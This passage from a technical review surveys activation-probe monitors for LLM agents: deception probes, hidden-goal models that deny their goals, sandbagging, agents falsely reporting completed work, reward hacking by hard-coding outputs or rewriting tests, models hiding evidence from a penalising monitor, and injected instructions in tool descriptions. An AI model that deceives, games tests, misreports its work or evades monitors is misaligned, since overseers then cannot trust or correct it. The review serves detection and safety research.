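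Each step gets six readings, from three appended questions with two inserted replies each. The larger probes read the question and the reply, and the smaller ones read only the last token of the reply. None of them reads the tool call itself. The results therefore show that information about the agent's actions reaches the tokens the probes read, but not that the tokens of the tool call carry the same signal as a lie in chat.

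This may help monitoring. The question lets the probe read from the same place in chat and agent steps, and most of the training transcripts share that place too. If the probe never has to read inside a tool call, it matters less whether a direction rotates or weakens there. The extra question does add some computation at every step.

The labels also affect what the AUROC means. A language model judged each step separately and marked the first one that pursued the side task. That step and all later ones count as positive, even if the later ones are ordinary. These labels suit a question about everything the agent has done so far, but the AUROC then measures how well the probe detects that a run has already gone wrong, rather than how well it identifies harmful calls.

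A more serious concern is that the side task is written in the system prompt, which affects the model's hidden states. A probe that detected only this prompt, and gave every step under it the same score, would reach an AUROC of 0.83 on Qwen3.5-397B in SHADE-Arena and 0.73 in BashArena. It would rank the positive steps above every step of an honest run but couldn't separate them from earlier steps in the same run. These figures would be higher if the probe also used how far along the run was. The real probes do much better, so they almost certainly respond to the actions too.

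Still, the lie in these tests is contextual, since both the instruction and the action are in the text. An agent that developed a hidden aim of its own would have no such instruction in its prompt. The probes also had an advantage over the text monitors they were compared with, which don't see the system prompt.

### With the reasoning kept, or without the question

The main results for Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 leave out the agent's earlier reasoning because the models' chat templates delete it when a new user message arrives. Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the SHADE-Arena test on Nemotron-3 with the reasoning kept. In Nano, the smallest of the three models, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.17, leaving it between 0.47 and 0.60. It fell by 0.03 to 0.08 in Super and changed by less than 0.02 in Ultra, the largest. The shortage of reasoning in the training data could explain the losses,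 though it evidently had little effect on the probes in Ultra.

Keeping the reasoning had the opposite effect in a test with multiple-choice questions. The team first found the answer a model gave consistently, then added a hint that the answer key had a different one. An example counted as deceptive if the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint to the user. The appended question was whether the model would have given the same answer without the answer key.

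Every probe improved when the reasoning stayed in the context, but the reasoning may have revealed which examples were deceptive. It mentioned the hint in 98 to 100% of the deceptive examples and 60 to 74% of the honest ones. As in the agent test, the probes read only the final exchange, so the reasoning could affect them only through the model's states at those later tokens.

The team also ran the probes on some chat answers without a follow-up question. One set of answers came from politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often give false answers. With the follow-up question, all four probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. In the larger Qwen models, every probe did worse without the follow-up question.

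The other set consists of denials from seven models with hidden goals. The axial probe's median AUROC was 0.94 with the reasoning and no question, and 0.90 with the question and no reasoning. Because both the question and the reasoning changed, this doesn't show that the question lowers the AUROC. The team had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the goal. When no question is added, that reasoning is part of the last turn, so the axial probe could use it directly.

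### One model, two personas

Cooney and colleagues made the seven models by fine-tuning Qwen models to behave in some hidden way and deny it when asked. One assumes that the user is a woman. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained an eighth model, whose goal depends on a single line of the system prompt. If the line lists the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. If the line lists the user as a free-tier customer, the model behaves like the original.

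The team asked the model about its goal under both conditions. For enterprise users, the axial probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997, and a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers caught 94% of the false denials. For free users, the probe's AUROC was 0.745, and it flagged only 2% of the denials.

The probe missed a lie in the second case only if the model believed its denial was false. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona doesn't believe it has a hidden goal, which would make its denial honest. The model's behaviour supports this, since it recommended the fictional provider in 158 of 159 relevant conversations with enterprise users and in none of 159 with free users.

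Either way, an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would miss the hidden goal that the same network has in another context. The agent tests avoid this problem because the system prompt that sets the side task is still in place when the model is questioned.

Another model does mathematics badly on purpose when the user writes in English. The axial probe barely detected its denials, with an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation began with an example of the behaviour. The team takes this as a sign that the model may not believe it has the goal until something in the context brings it up. But the example also puts evidence against the denial into the transcript. That makes the lie more like the contextual lies in the training data, which could explain some of the improvement.

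It is also unclear how much the probe adds beyond asking the model whether it lied. For hidden goals, most of the useful information seems to come from asking. As a baseline, the team asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to "No" and "Yes". Across the eight models, this baseline had a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the axial probe. With 2% of honest answers flagged, it caught a median of 39% of the lies, and the axial probe caught 40%.

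### Why an earlier test found less

Cooney and colleagues had reached a much less favourable conclusion about models trained to lie. They point out that a model trained to say something false may not be lying, because it may now believe the statement or have learned to say it by reflex. So they built 13 models that state their hidden beliefs in their reasoning and deny them in their answers, and checked that the beliefs also affected the models' behaviour on other tasks.

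Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. On lies that a prompt had asked for, the two probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models, the same three detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The best of them was a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie in the last message". A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, but the selection gave it an advantage, because every hidden belief had to be visible in the reasoning.

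Hollinsworth and colleagues found a median AUROC of 0.94 for their axial probe and 0.75 for that older follow-up probe on the seven models they had borrowed. The choice of threshold can't explain much of the older probe's weakness. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of at most about 0.68, and the probe reached 0.65.

To find the cause of the gap, the team trained single-layer linear probes on FIBS, which had medians of 0.74 to 0.86 across the four deeper layers. The axial design accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 gap when compared with the best of these layers, and for all of it when compared with the worst. The rest, at most about 0.11, comes from other differences that the team didn't separate, including the training data, the comparison answers and the older probe's use of an appended question where the axial probe read the denial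 directly.

A larger training set isn't enough, because at its worst layer, a linear probe trained on FIBS did no better than the older probe. The axial probe doesn't always score higher either. On the model that does mathematics badly, it scored 0.70 against about 0.74.

### Lying on instruction and lying unprompted

The drop that Cooney and colleagues found suggests that the model may represent a lie told on request differently from other lies. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested a related difference in one chat model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the instructed setting, the system prompt tells the model to answer honestly, fabricate or omit something. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt only gives an incentive, such as a fine for an honest report.

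Luikham trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt or on the tokens of the response. The table gives the main results at layer 35.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| spontaneous, response | spontaneous, response | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| spontaneous, response | instructed, response | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| instructed, end of prompt | spontaneous, response | 0.893 | 0.918 |
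| spontaneous, end of prompt | spontaneous, end of prompt | 0.530 | 0.604 |

A probe trained at the end of the prompt can therefore work on the response, but this depends on the layer. In the run for which Luikham reports several layers, the third probe in the table was at chance at layers 20 and 25 and reached 0.873 at layer 35.

The last row matters more for monitoring. When the model lies without an instruction, its activations at the decision position poorly predict the lie. Instructed lies are easier to predict there because the prompt already contains the instruction. Many of the studies of refusal and tool choice use only this position, and a deception monitor that did the same would miss most spontaneous lies.

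Probes also transfer less well from instructed to spontaneous lies than in the other direction, and the difference is largest when they must also name the kind of deception. A probe of this kind trained on instructed responses correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, though it recognised nearly all the honest answers. One trained on spontaneous responses identified at least 92% of each class of instructed response.

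The directions for the two settings overlap in the response, with a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. At the end of the prompt, the cosines are only 0.05 and 0.01. Spontaneous lies are barely readable at that point, so their direction is probably very noisy, which would lower the cosine even if the underlying signals matched.

The ranking of positions was different for steering, where directions from the end of the prompt controlled deception better than directions from the response. Among spontaneous fabrications, subtracting the end-of-prompt direction for spontaneous deception made 86% of the answers honest, and subtracting the one for instructed deception made 97% honest. Random directions made 35% honest. Luikham first scaled every direction to the same length, so a difference too small to classify single prompts could still strongly affect the output.

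Luikham concludes that instructed directions steer better, but the evidence is mixed. The fabrication percentages differ by three answers (25 versus 28 of 29). On spontaneous prompts, the spontaneous direction had the larger effect on omission, both when added and when subtracted at the standard strength.

### Scoring the agent's own text

Two studies of agents do not append a question. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks across simulated applications such as e-mail and shopping, and added pressures such as an order from an authority or a corrupted file. A language model then compared the agent's reports with what the agent had seen and done, and distinguished falsification (a claim that the record contradicts), concealment (leaving out a known fact that belonged in the report) and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem). In one run,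 Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible e-mail thread.

The team trained a linear probe for each type of deception. Each probe scores the tokens the agent wrote throughout the run, and the highest token score becomes the run's score. The results below are for runs by Gemini models.

| Target | Deceptive runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
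|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three types | 39 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

Only two deceptive runs fall outside the falsification group, so the paper gives no separate results for concealment or equivocation, and the second row is still almost entirely a test of falsification. At the 5% threshold, the falsification probe alone caught all 37 of its runs, while the combined detector caught 29 of 39. The other two probes probably added false alarms, which required stricter thresholds for all three.

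The false-alarm rates are also per turn, so they understate how often a monitor would flag an honest run. Runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 5% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 56% of honest 16-turn runs.

A deeper limit is that the team probed a different model from the one that lied. Gemini's hidden states aren't available, so the team fed its transcripts to an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that. The result shows that a model's hidden states differ when the run it reads contains a false report, but not how a model represents its own deception while it acts.

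Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, probed the same model that lied. They ran Qwen3-14B as an agent on tasks it couldn't complete honestly, for instance because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The set-up included no instruction to deceive. The model could report the problem or pretend to have succeeded, for example by guessing or fabricating a file.

They located the first step that revealed whether a run would be honest or deceptive, and used only the hidden states from earlier steps. For each layer, they averaged the states over the response tokens of each step and then over the steps. A detector compared this average with those of honest and deceptive training runs. On 500 test runs, half of them deceptive, it predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.894. When they removed the last seven of these steps and trained a new detector, the AUROC was 0.904.

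The signal therefore seems to appear well before the lie. But only runs with at least eight earlier steps have anything left after the removal, so the second figure may come from longer and possibly easier runs. The first detector also scored 0.899 on the shortened windows without retraining. The representation therefore seems stable across the run, although some of that stability is expected because each full window contains the shortened one.

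Li, Guo and colleagues' detectors performed better as a run progressed. Their average AUROC was 0.512, close to chance, when applied to the first step alone, and 0.800 after ten steps. The researchers didn't refit the detectors for these early steps, so the low initial score could mean that the model hadn't yet leaned either way, or that it represented the tendency differently at first.

They also steered runs that the detector had flagged, pushing the hidden states at every layer towards the average for honest runs. This turned 56% of the selected deceptive runs into honest ones, which suggests that the hidden states influence the outcome as well as predict it.

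This comes closer to testing deception inside an agent's steps than any result that uses an appended question. But averaging over all the response tokens in a step mixes together whatever kinds of text the step contains. Scoring the reasoning, tool calls and messages to the user separately, on the same runs, would show which of them the signal comes from and whether one direction works for all three.

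## Probe monitors tested on reasoning, tool descriptions and agent code

Most of what an agent writes never reaches the user. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) counts the tokens that agents produce in five kinds of work. With reasoning switched on, 29 to 41% of Qwen's output tokens are reasoning and, in four of the five kinds of work, 51 to 64% are tool calls. Without reasoning, 88 to 98% of Gemma's output tokens are tool calls. A monitor that works only on answers would miss nearly all of this, so researchers have also tested probes on reasoning, on the tool descriptions in the prompt and on the code an agent writes.

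### Forecasting the answer from the reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared probes with monitors that read the reasoning as text. They gave harmful requests to five open-weight reasoning models, cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model answer from there. Both the probes and the text monitors had to predict whether that answer would be safe.

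The probe is a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the reasoning so far. The text monitors included GPT-4.1-nano, the harmfulness classifiers that come with the safety benchmarks, and ModernBERT, a small language model that the team fine-tuned for the task.

The table gives StrongREJECT benchmark results on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of predicted safe answers that are safe with the share of safe answers the monitor finds. PR-AUC measures a similar trade-off but, like AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold.

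| Model | Probe, F1 | Best text monitor, F1 | Probe, PR-AUC | Best text monitor, PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe has a higher F1 in every model, but a clearly higher PR-AUC in only two. In the R1-distilled models, the text monitors rank the cases about as well or better, so the probe's lead in F1 may come largely from its threshold. The probe learned its threshold from the model's own answers, whereas the benchmark classifiers use a threshold designed for judging whether a text is harmful.

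ModernBERT is the fairest comparison, because it trained on the same labels as the probe. For s1.1-7B, it reached an F1 of 43.6 on StrongREJECT and 65.0 on HarmBench, against 69.1 and 73.7 for the probe. (The paper prints exactly the same ModernBERT figures for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on StrongREJECT, error margins included, so one of the two entries is probably a copying mistake.)

People did worse than the probe too. Seven graduate students read the reasoning for 60 examples, and those who had studied 100 labelled examples beforehand did worse than those who hadn't. In interviews, they seemed to have picked up on irrelevant cues such as length. The reasoning can also mislead a careful reader. In one example, s1.1 writes in its reasoning that a request is illegal and that it shouldn't answer, but then gives the instructions.

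The forecast improves steadily as the model reasons. In s1.1-7B, F1 rises from about 50 before the first sentence to between 75 and 80 at the end, without the dip that Ri and colleagues found using a different measure. Chan and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs about half the reasoning for a reliable forecast.

They also trained separate probes to forecast a fixed number of sentences ahead, and these did worse than the probe trained on complete reasoning. This suggests that the direction predicting a safe answer changes little during the reasoning. But fewer traces are long enough for each of these forecasts, so the separate probes may simply have had less training data.

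### What the shape of the score adds

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, used every token of the prompt and reasoning to predict harmful answers in seven reasoning models. Their probe computes its score in four steps:

1. At each of 12 to 14 layers, a small neural network turns every token's hidden state into 256 numbers.
2. For each of these numbers, the probe keeps the largest value so far.
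3. A weighted sum of the 256 maxima gives the layer's score.
4. Another weighted sum combines the layers' scores, and a logistic function turns the result into a probability.

Repeating this after every token produces a curve. For one layer, the first three steps are

$$u_t=\max_{i\le t}\phi(h_i),\qquad s_t=w\cdot u_t+b$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$, $\phi$ is the neural network, and the maximum applies to each number separately.

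Suppose the network outputs only two numbers, one that responds to planning something harmful and one that responds to deciding to refuse. Their weights are 1 and −1 respectively, and $b$ is 0. The table compares the running maximum with two alternatives. One applies the same weights to the average of the outputs so far, and the other applies them to only the last token's output.

| Token | Network's output | Running maximum | Score from maximum | Score from average | Score from last token |
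|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | (2, 3) | −1 | −0.33 | −3 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (2, 3) | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |

The last-token score fluctuates from token to token, while the score from the maximum changes only when an output exceeds its previous maximum. Because some weights are negative, this score can fall even though the maxima never do. In long runs, it can also fail to rise when harmful planning resumes. If the model returned to harmful planning at token 5 with an output of (2, 0), the maximum would still be (2, 3) and the score would stay at −1.

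Across the seven models and four kinds of training data, last-token probes had an average AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.913 for averaging over tokens and 0.925 for taking the maximum. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that pooling over tokens is necessary.

But much of that gap comes from the training data. The standard training texts are ready-made conversations inside a template, so the last token belongs to the template and is very different from the end of a model's reasoning. With those texts, the last-token probe scores 0.71 on average and the averaging probe 0.93. When the probes train on the models' own reasoning, so that training and testing use the same kind of token, the scores rise to 0.86 and 0.95, and more than half of the gap disappears.

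The team computed 55 features from the curve to capture its shape, such as its slope, its largest drop from a peak and its jump where the reasoning begins. A second classifier predicted the outcome from these features. The table compares this classifier with using only the curve's final value, across 112 combinations of model, training data and test data.

| AUROC of the final value | Combinations | Average gain from the shape | Combinations that improved |
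|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.70 | 34 | 0.217 | 34 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 29 | 0.068 | 27 |
| 0.80 or above | 49 | 0.000 | 28 |

The shape helps where the probe has failed to transfer and adds nothing on average where the probe works. Some of the gain has little to do with shape. On the Aegis dataset, the probe's final value for Gemma 4 12B has an AUROC of 0.307, so it tends to score harmful answers below safe ones. Reversing the score would give 0.693 with no extra information, compared with 0.802 for the shape classifier. The shape classifier could correct such errors because it was trained on the models' actual answers, while the probe was trained only on the templates.

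Monitoring hidden states would be most valuable when the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful, which happened in 3 to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. With thresholds that flagged 5% of safe answers, the final value caught 38.4% of 508 such cases and the shape classifier caught 42.1%. The difference isn't statistically significant. Both did much better than guessing but missed more than half of these harmful answers.

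The shape classifier also needs little of the reasoning, with an average AUROC of 0.906 after the first 5% and 0.944 at the end. F1 rose more steeply in the study by Chan and colleagues, probably because all their requests were harmful. Chrabąszcz and colleagues included benign requests too, so much of the outcome can be predicted from the prompt alone.

### A probe that fails on tool descriptions

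Agents also read text that the user didn't write. Tools may come from outside companies, and an attacker can hide an instruction in a tool's description. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) placed each of 50 harmful instructions either in the user's message or in a tool description. They made a benign version of each prompt, about the same length, and trained linear probes to distinguish the two from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The table gives the probes' accuracy at four of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. Guessing would give 50%.

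| Trained on | Tested on | Layer 16 | Layer 32 | Layer 48 | Layer 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| messages | messages | 99% | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| descriptions | descriptions | 87% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| messages | descriptions | 56% | 50% | 59% | 50% |
| descriptions | messages | 75% | 80% | 60% | 55% |

In GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy was 94 to 100% when training and testing used the same location, and about 50% across locations in the middle of the network.

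In Syed and Yasaei's results for Llama, a linear probe trained on tool descriptions classifies 87 to 93% of them correctly, so linear probes can detect the signal there. This suggests that a probe trained on user messages misses the signal in tool descriptions because something differs between the two locations. That explanation is simpler than Syed and Yasaei's conclusion that the models encode the signal in a non-linear way that linear probes miss.

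That difference could be a rotation or an offset. An offset can reduce accuracy to chance without changing the ranking of examples, so AUROC would distinguish them, but the paper reports only accuracy. In the earlier layers, probes trained on descriptions got 75 to 80% of messages right, so the two locations share at least part of the signal there.

The high accuracies within one location may also overstate how well the probes detect harm. A language model wrote the benign versions, so a probe could learn that model's writing style instead. In a first attempt without matched lengths, the probes reached 100% accuracy from length alone.

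The evidence for a non-linear signal comes from patching. Syed and Yasaei replaced the last token's hidden state in a benign prompt with the state from its harmful counterpart. In Llama's later layers, this moved the output towards that of the harmful prompt. But the two prompts led to different first tokens in only 6 of the 50 cases, and the patch flipped 5 of those.

In GPT-OSS, patching the hidden state at the last layer restored 100% of the harmful prompt's effect. This result is guaranteed because the model computes its next token from that state. Replacing a whole hidden state shows that something in it affects the output, but not whether that something represents harm or is encoded linearly.

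The failure across locations is more severe than the modest loss Rodríguez and colleagues found between conversation and tool use. In their experiment, the harmful request stayed in the user's message, whereas here the harmful text is somewhere it doesn't express what the user wants. A monitor for planted instructions therefore needs training examples from tool descriptions, even if a probe trained on chat still detects harmful users.

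### Cheating in an agent's code

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on code as a model wrote it. Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve a programming problem. After each turn, a separate program ran the model's code and returned the test results, so the code blocks worked like tool calls. The model could cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs or, in half of the set-up, by rewriting the tests. The system prompts permitted cheating. Another language model labelled the final files of most of the 173,561 runs.

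The probes read the tokens the model wrote in its final turn. The main one, MultiMax, scores each token from its hidden states at two layers and averages the eight highest scores. A second set of probes averages the states or uses only the last one, either over the whole turn or only inside code blocks, but the team adds all of these into one score.

The main results are broken down by the two kinds of task and by how much of the turn has been written, but not by segment, so they don't show whether the evidence comes from the code or from the text around it. The model also had little room to reason, because each turn was limited to 600 tokens.

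The table gives AUROCs for runs on the same problem. These runs share a system prompt, so a probe cannot raise its AUROC by detecting that the prompt permits cheating, as may have happened in the tests of deception probes on agents.

| Monitor | Model can edit the tests | Tests are read-only |
|---|---|---|
| MultiMax | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Probe on an added question about honesty | 0.986 | 0.997 |
| Classifier using 22 features of the files | 0.991 | 0.973 |
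| Qwen3-8B reading the files as text | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Generation probes plus file features | 0.996 | 0.999 |

MultiMax does nearly as well as a probe on an added question, so the question isn't essential in this setting. Simple features of the finished files, such as whether a test case has disappeared, do about as well as either. Since the cheating is visible in the code, the probes' main advantage is that they can detect it earlier. MultiMax reaches 0.949 when the model has written three quarters of its final turn. The second set of probes rises from 0.650 after a tenth of the turn to 0.831 halfway through and 0.974 at the end, so much of the signal appears only as the model writes the cheat.

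The labels matter more than the choice of probe. When Jiang and colleagues counted only successful cheats as positive, their detectors scored 0.133 to 0.650 at ranking attempts to cheat on the problems with editable tests, often far worse than guessing. In the training data for those problems, only 294 of 11,003 attempts succeeded. Thousands of tampered tests therefore carried the label "negative", and the detectors could learn to treat tampering as evidence against cheating.

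Good results in one environment are also a poor guide to results in another. MultiMax and a similar probe that weights tokens by attention scored almost the same on the original problems, but on a different coding benchmark MultiMax fell to 0.634 while the other probe reached 0.917.

The signal can also peak at different points in different models. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned small models on examples of gaming a reward and scored each token as the models reasoned. The score fell during the reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B and rose towards the end in Qwen2.5-7B. Their classifiers learned to tell the fine-tuned model from an ordinary one, so the score may partly reflect the fine-tuning rather than what the model is doing in a given answer. They also compared reasoning with direct answers only in separate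 runs.

Two other projects come close to comparing segments. *RealControlBench* (2026) includes a test of whether models distinguish safe from unsafe agent actions in context, but each example combines the reasoning, the command and its arguments. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures the same parts of reward hacking, such as predicting whether the grader will accept a solution, in written reasoning, replies to later questions and hidden states. But the hidden states come from a fixed set of submitted solutions, so they can't show how the representation changes from reasoning to action in one run.

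### When training penalises what a monitor reads

Developers can also use a monitor's score as a penalty in training, but the model may then learn to hide the signs the monitor detects instead of behaving better. Jiang and colleagues tested this by subtracting the score from the reward while they trained Qwen3-8B. When the monitor was a classifier based on word frequencies, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 within 240 steps. The model had largely stopped writing comments in its cheating code, and cheats made up 46% of the solutions that passed the tests. A hidden-state probe that was not used in that training still flagged 96% of the cheats.

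The probe also remained reliable when its own score determined the penalty. With a strong penalty, 1 to 5% of passing solutions were cheats, compared with 82 to 91% without one. With the weakest penalty the share was still 81%, but this doesn't mean the model had learned to fool the probe. A passing solution earned 1 point and the penalty was at most 0.5, so even a detected cheat scored higher than an honest failure.

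A penalty based on the 22 features of the files also kept working during training. It held cheating at 1.2%, and the model didn't find a way around it within 240 steps. A model can leave out comments and still cheat, but any answer it hard-codes has to appear in the code. Whether a monitor keeps working may therefore depend more on whether the model can cheat without producing the evidence the monitor uses than on whether that evidence is text or hidden states. The longest of these runs lasted 360 steps, and more training might still teach a model to cheat without triggering the probe.

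## Designing probes and interventions for a whole run

A monitor raises an alarm when a probe's score crosses a threshold. Most of the studies so far report AUROC, which does not test any particular threshold. When a monitor covers a whole run, the threshold is often the first part to fail.

### A threshold carried from chat to tool calls

Suppose a probe's scores in chat are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for benign cases, a mean of 2 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign cases and catches 37% of harmful ones. Now suppose every score is 1 lower in tool calls. The AUROC stays at 0.92, but the same threshold catches only 9% of harmful calls. If every score were 1 higher instead, the threshold would catch 75% of harmful calls and flag 9% of benign ones.

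Subtracting each segment's benign mean fixes this. The benign mean in tool calls is −1, so the subtraction adds 1 to every score and detection returns to 37%. The correction requires no retraining, only benign examples, which are easy to collect. Real models show shifts of this kind. In the dense models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested, adding tools lowered the harm reading of most requests.

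But detection also falls to 9% if the signal in tool calls is half as strong or has rotated by 60 degrees. Benign cases then still average 0, so subtracting their average changes nothing. Benign scores help to distinguish an offset from a weaker or rotated signal, because the offset lowers false alarms on tool calls from 1% to 0.04%, while the other two leave them at 1%.

Subtracting the mean also does not correct for the spread. If benign scores in tool calls had a standard deviation of 1.5, the corrected probe would flag 6% of them. Choosing a threshold on benign tool calls accounts for both.

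### What each remedy recovers

The table gives the share of harmful tool calls that each remedy catches in this example. Every row except the first allows a 1% false-alarm rate on tool calls.

| Remedy | All scores 1 lower | Signal half as strong | Direction turned by 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chat probe and threshold) | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Subtract the benign mean, or set a separate threshold | 37% | 9% | 9% |
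| One probe trained on chat and tool calls | 37% | 9% | 28% |
| Separate probe for tool calls | 37% | 9% | 37% |

A linear probe trained on equal shares of chat and tool calls learns a direction halfway between the two, 30 degrees from each. In the rotated case, it therefore catches 28% in tool calls, but detection in chat falls from 37% to 28%. The 37% in this probe's first column depends on it being able to identify the segment from the hidden states and cancel the offset. This is plausible because Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that hidden states encode the segment a text seems to belong to.

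Training data from the right segment can matter a great deal, as it did for Syed and Yasaei's probes on tool descriptions. Covering a whole run this way requires labelled examples of harm in every segment, and these are scarce for tool calls and even scarcer for reasoning.

None of these remedies helps with a weaker signal, because they all read the same token at the same layer. A larger probe can gather more evidence. If four tokens carried the weak signal with independent noise, averaging them would halve the noise and bring detection back to 37%. The real gain would be smaller because neighbouring tokens share much of their noise. But larger probes need more data. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that detection of sabotage was still improving with their full training set of about 153,000 transcripts.

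Their other remedy, an appended question, avoids having to read inside a tool call, but the monitor can stop the call only if the surrounding program holds it until the score arrives. The question's wording may also need to fit the setting. In BashArena, where runs are long, the team asked specifically about a hidden side task because a more general question gave false positives.

Even a good correction may leave a gap at strict thresholds. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes between models rather than between segments of a run. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless exchanges, the share of harmful cases caught at a 10% false-alarm rate fell from 82.0% to 55.4%. Calibration raised it only to 63.5%. Since all three figures use the same false-alarm rate, a constant offset in the probe's scores can't explain the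 loss.

### How many benign runs a threshold needs

Hollinsworth and colleagues set their strict thresholds on the same steps they then scored. Their detection rates therefore show how well the probes separate the two classes, but not whether a threshold chosen in advance would perform as well.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, fixed the alarm thresholds in advance. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B, acting as an agent, received a tool result containing a planted instruction. Probes used the hidden states just before the model's next output to predict whether the model would follow the instruction. Gao ran each case ten times and counted it as flagged if any attempt raised an alarm.

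A probe that averaged over tokens reached an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. A probe on the last token, with a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, flagged 14 of the 75 cases with safe attempts (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a result that high would occur about once in 600 tries.

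The 0.92 and the zero are not fully comparable, because the AUROC ranks single attempts while the alarm uses the highest score from up to ten attempts. A monitor that used only visible text and metadata flagged 20% at the same setting, so the problem is not specific to hidden states. Still, the thresholds failed on new tasks even though the benchmark, decision position and model stayed the same, and moving from chat to tool calls is a larger change.

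Gao also calculates how many benign cases are needed to set a threshold. Suppose the threshold is the highest of $m$ benign scores. It will flag more than 5% of new benign cases only if all $m$ scores fell in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of $0.95^m$. Keeping that risk below 5% requires at least 59 cases. Gao's test on browser tasks had only 23 independent benign cases, so no threshold could meet this requirement, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

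For a 1% false-alarm rate, the same rule requires 299 cases. The cases have to be independent, so a thousand tool calls from one task don't count as a thousand cases.

Setting a separate threshold for each segment requires more benign runs, because any of the thresholds can trigger an alarm. To flag at most 1% of benign runs with three thresholds, each can flag only about a third of a percent, which takes 898 benign runs to calibrate. Correcting the scores for each segment's mean and spread, then setting one threshold on the highest corrected score in the run, takes only 299, plus enough benign text from each segment to estimate its mean and spread.

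### Signals that last a few tokens

The harmful part of a run may be very short, such as the argument that names the folder to delete. Whether a probe detects it then depends on how the probe combines its token scores. In the table below, harmful or stray tokens score 5 and all others score 0.

| Pooling method | 10 harmful tokens in 1,000 | 10 harmful tokens in 100,000 | 1 stray token in 1,000 |
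|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attention | 4.5 | 0.45 | 2.5 |
| Highest average of 10 neighbouring tokens | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes a short signal, and more so in longer runs. Taking the maximum score preserves the signal, but a single stray token can then cause a false alarm. False alarms also become more likely as runs get longer. If errors on different tokens are independent, a threshold that falsely flags 1% of 1,000-token runs will falsely flag 63% of 100,000-token runs.

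Attention pooling, one of the designs in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), averages the tokens using learned weights. The table is based on the assumption that high-scoring tokens get 1,000 times the weight of ordinary ones. That is enough for them to dominate the average in a short text, but in a long one the many ordinary tokens outweigh them.

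The last row is the maximum of rolling means, one of the probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). It filters out isolated spikes and keeps a signal that fills the window. It can miss a signal much shorter than the window, so the right width may differ between a paragraph of reasoning and a tool call with a single harmful argument.

### Probes in production

Kramár, Engels and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they built probes to detect requests for cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on much longer ones, with benign inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

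| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax (sum of several maxima) | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within 10-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
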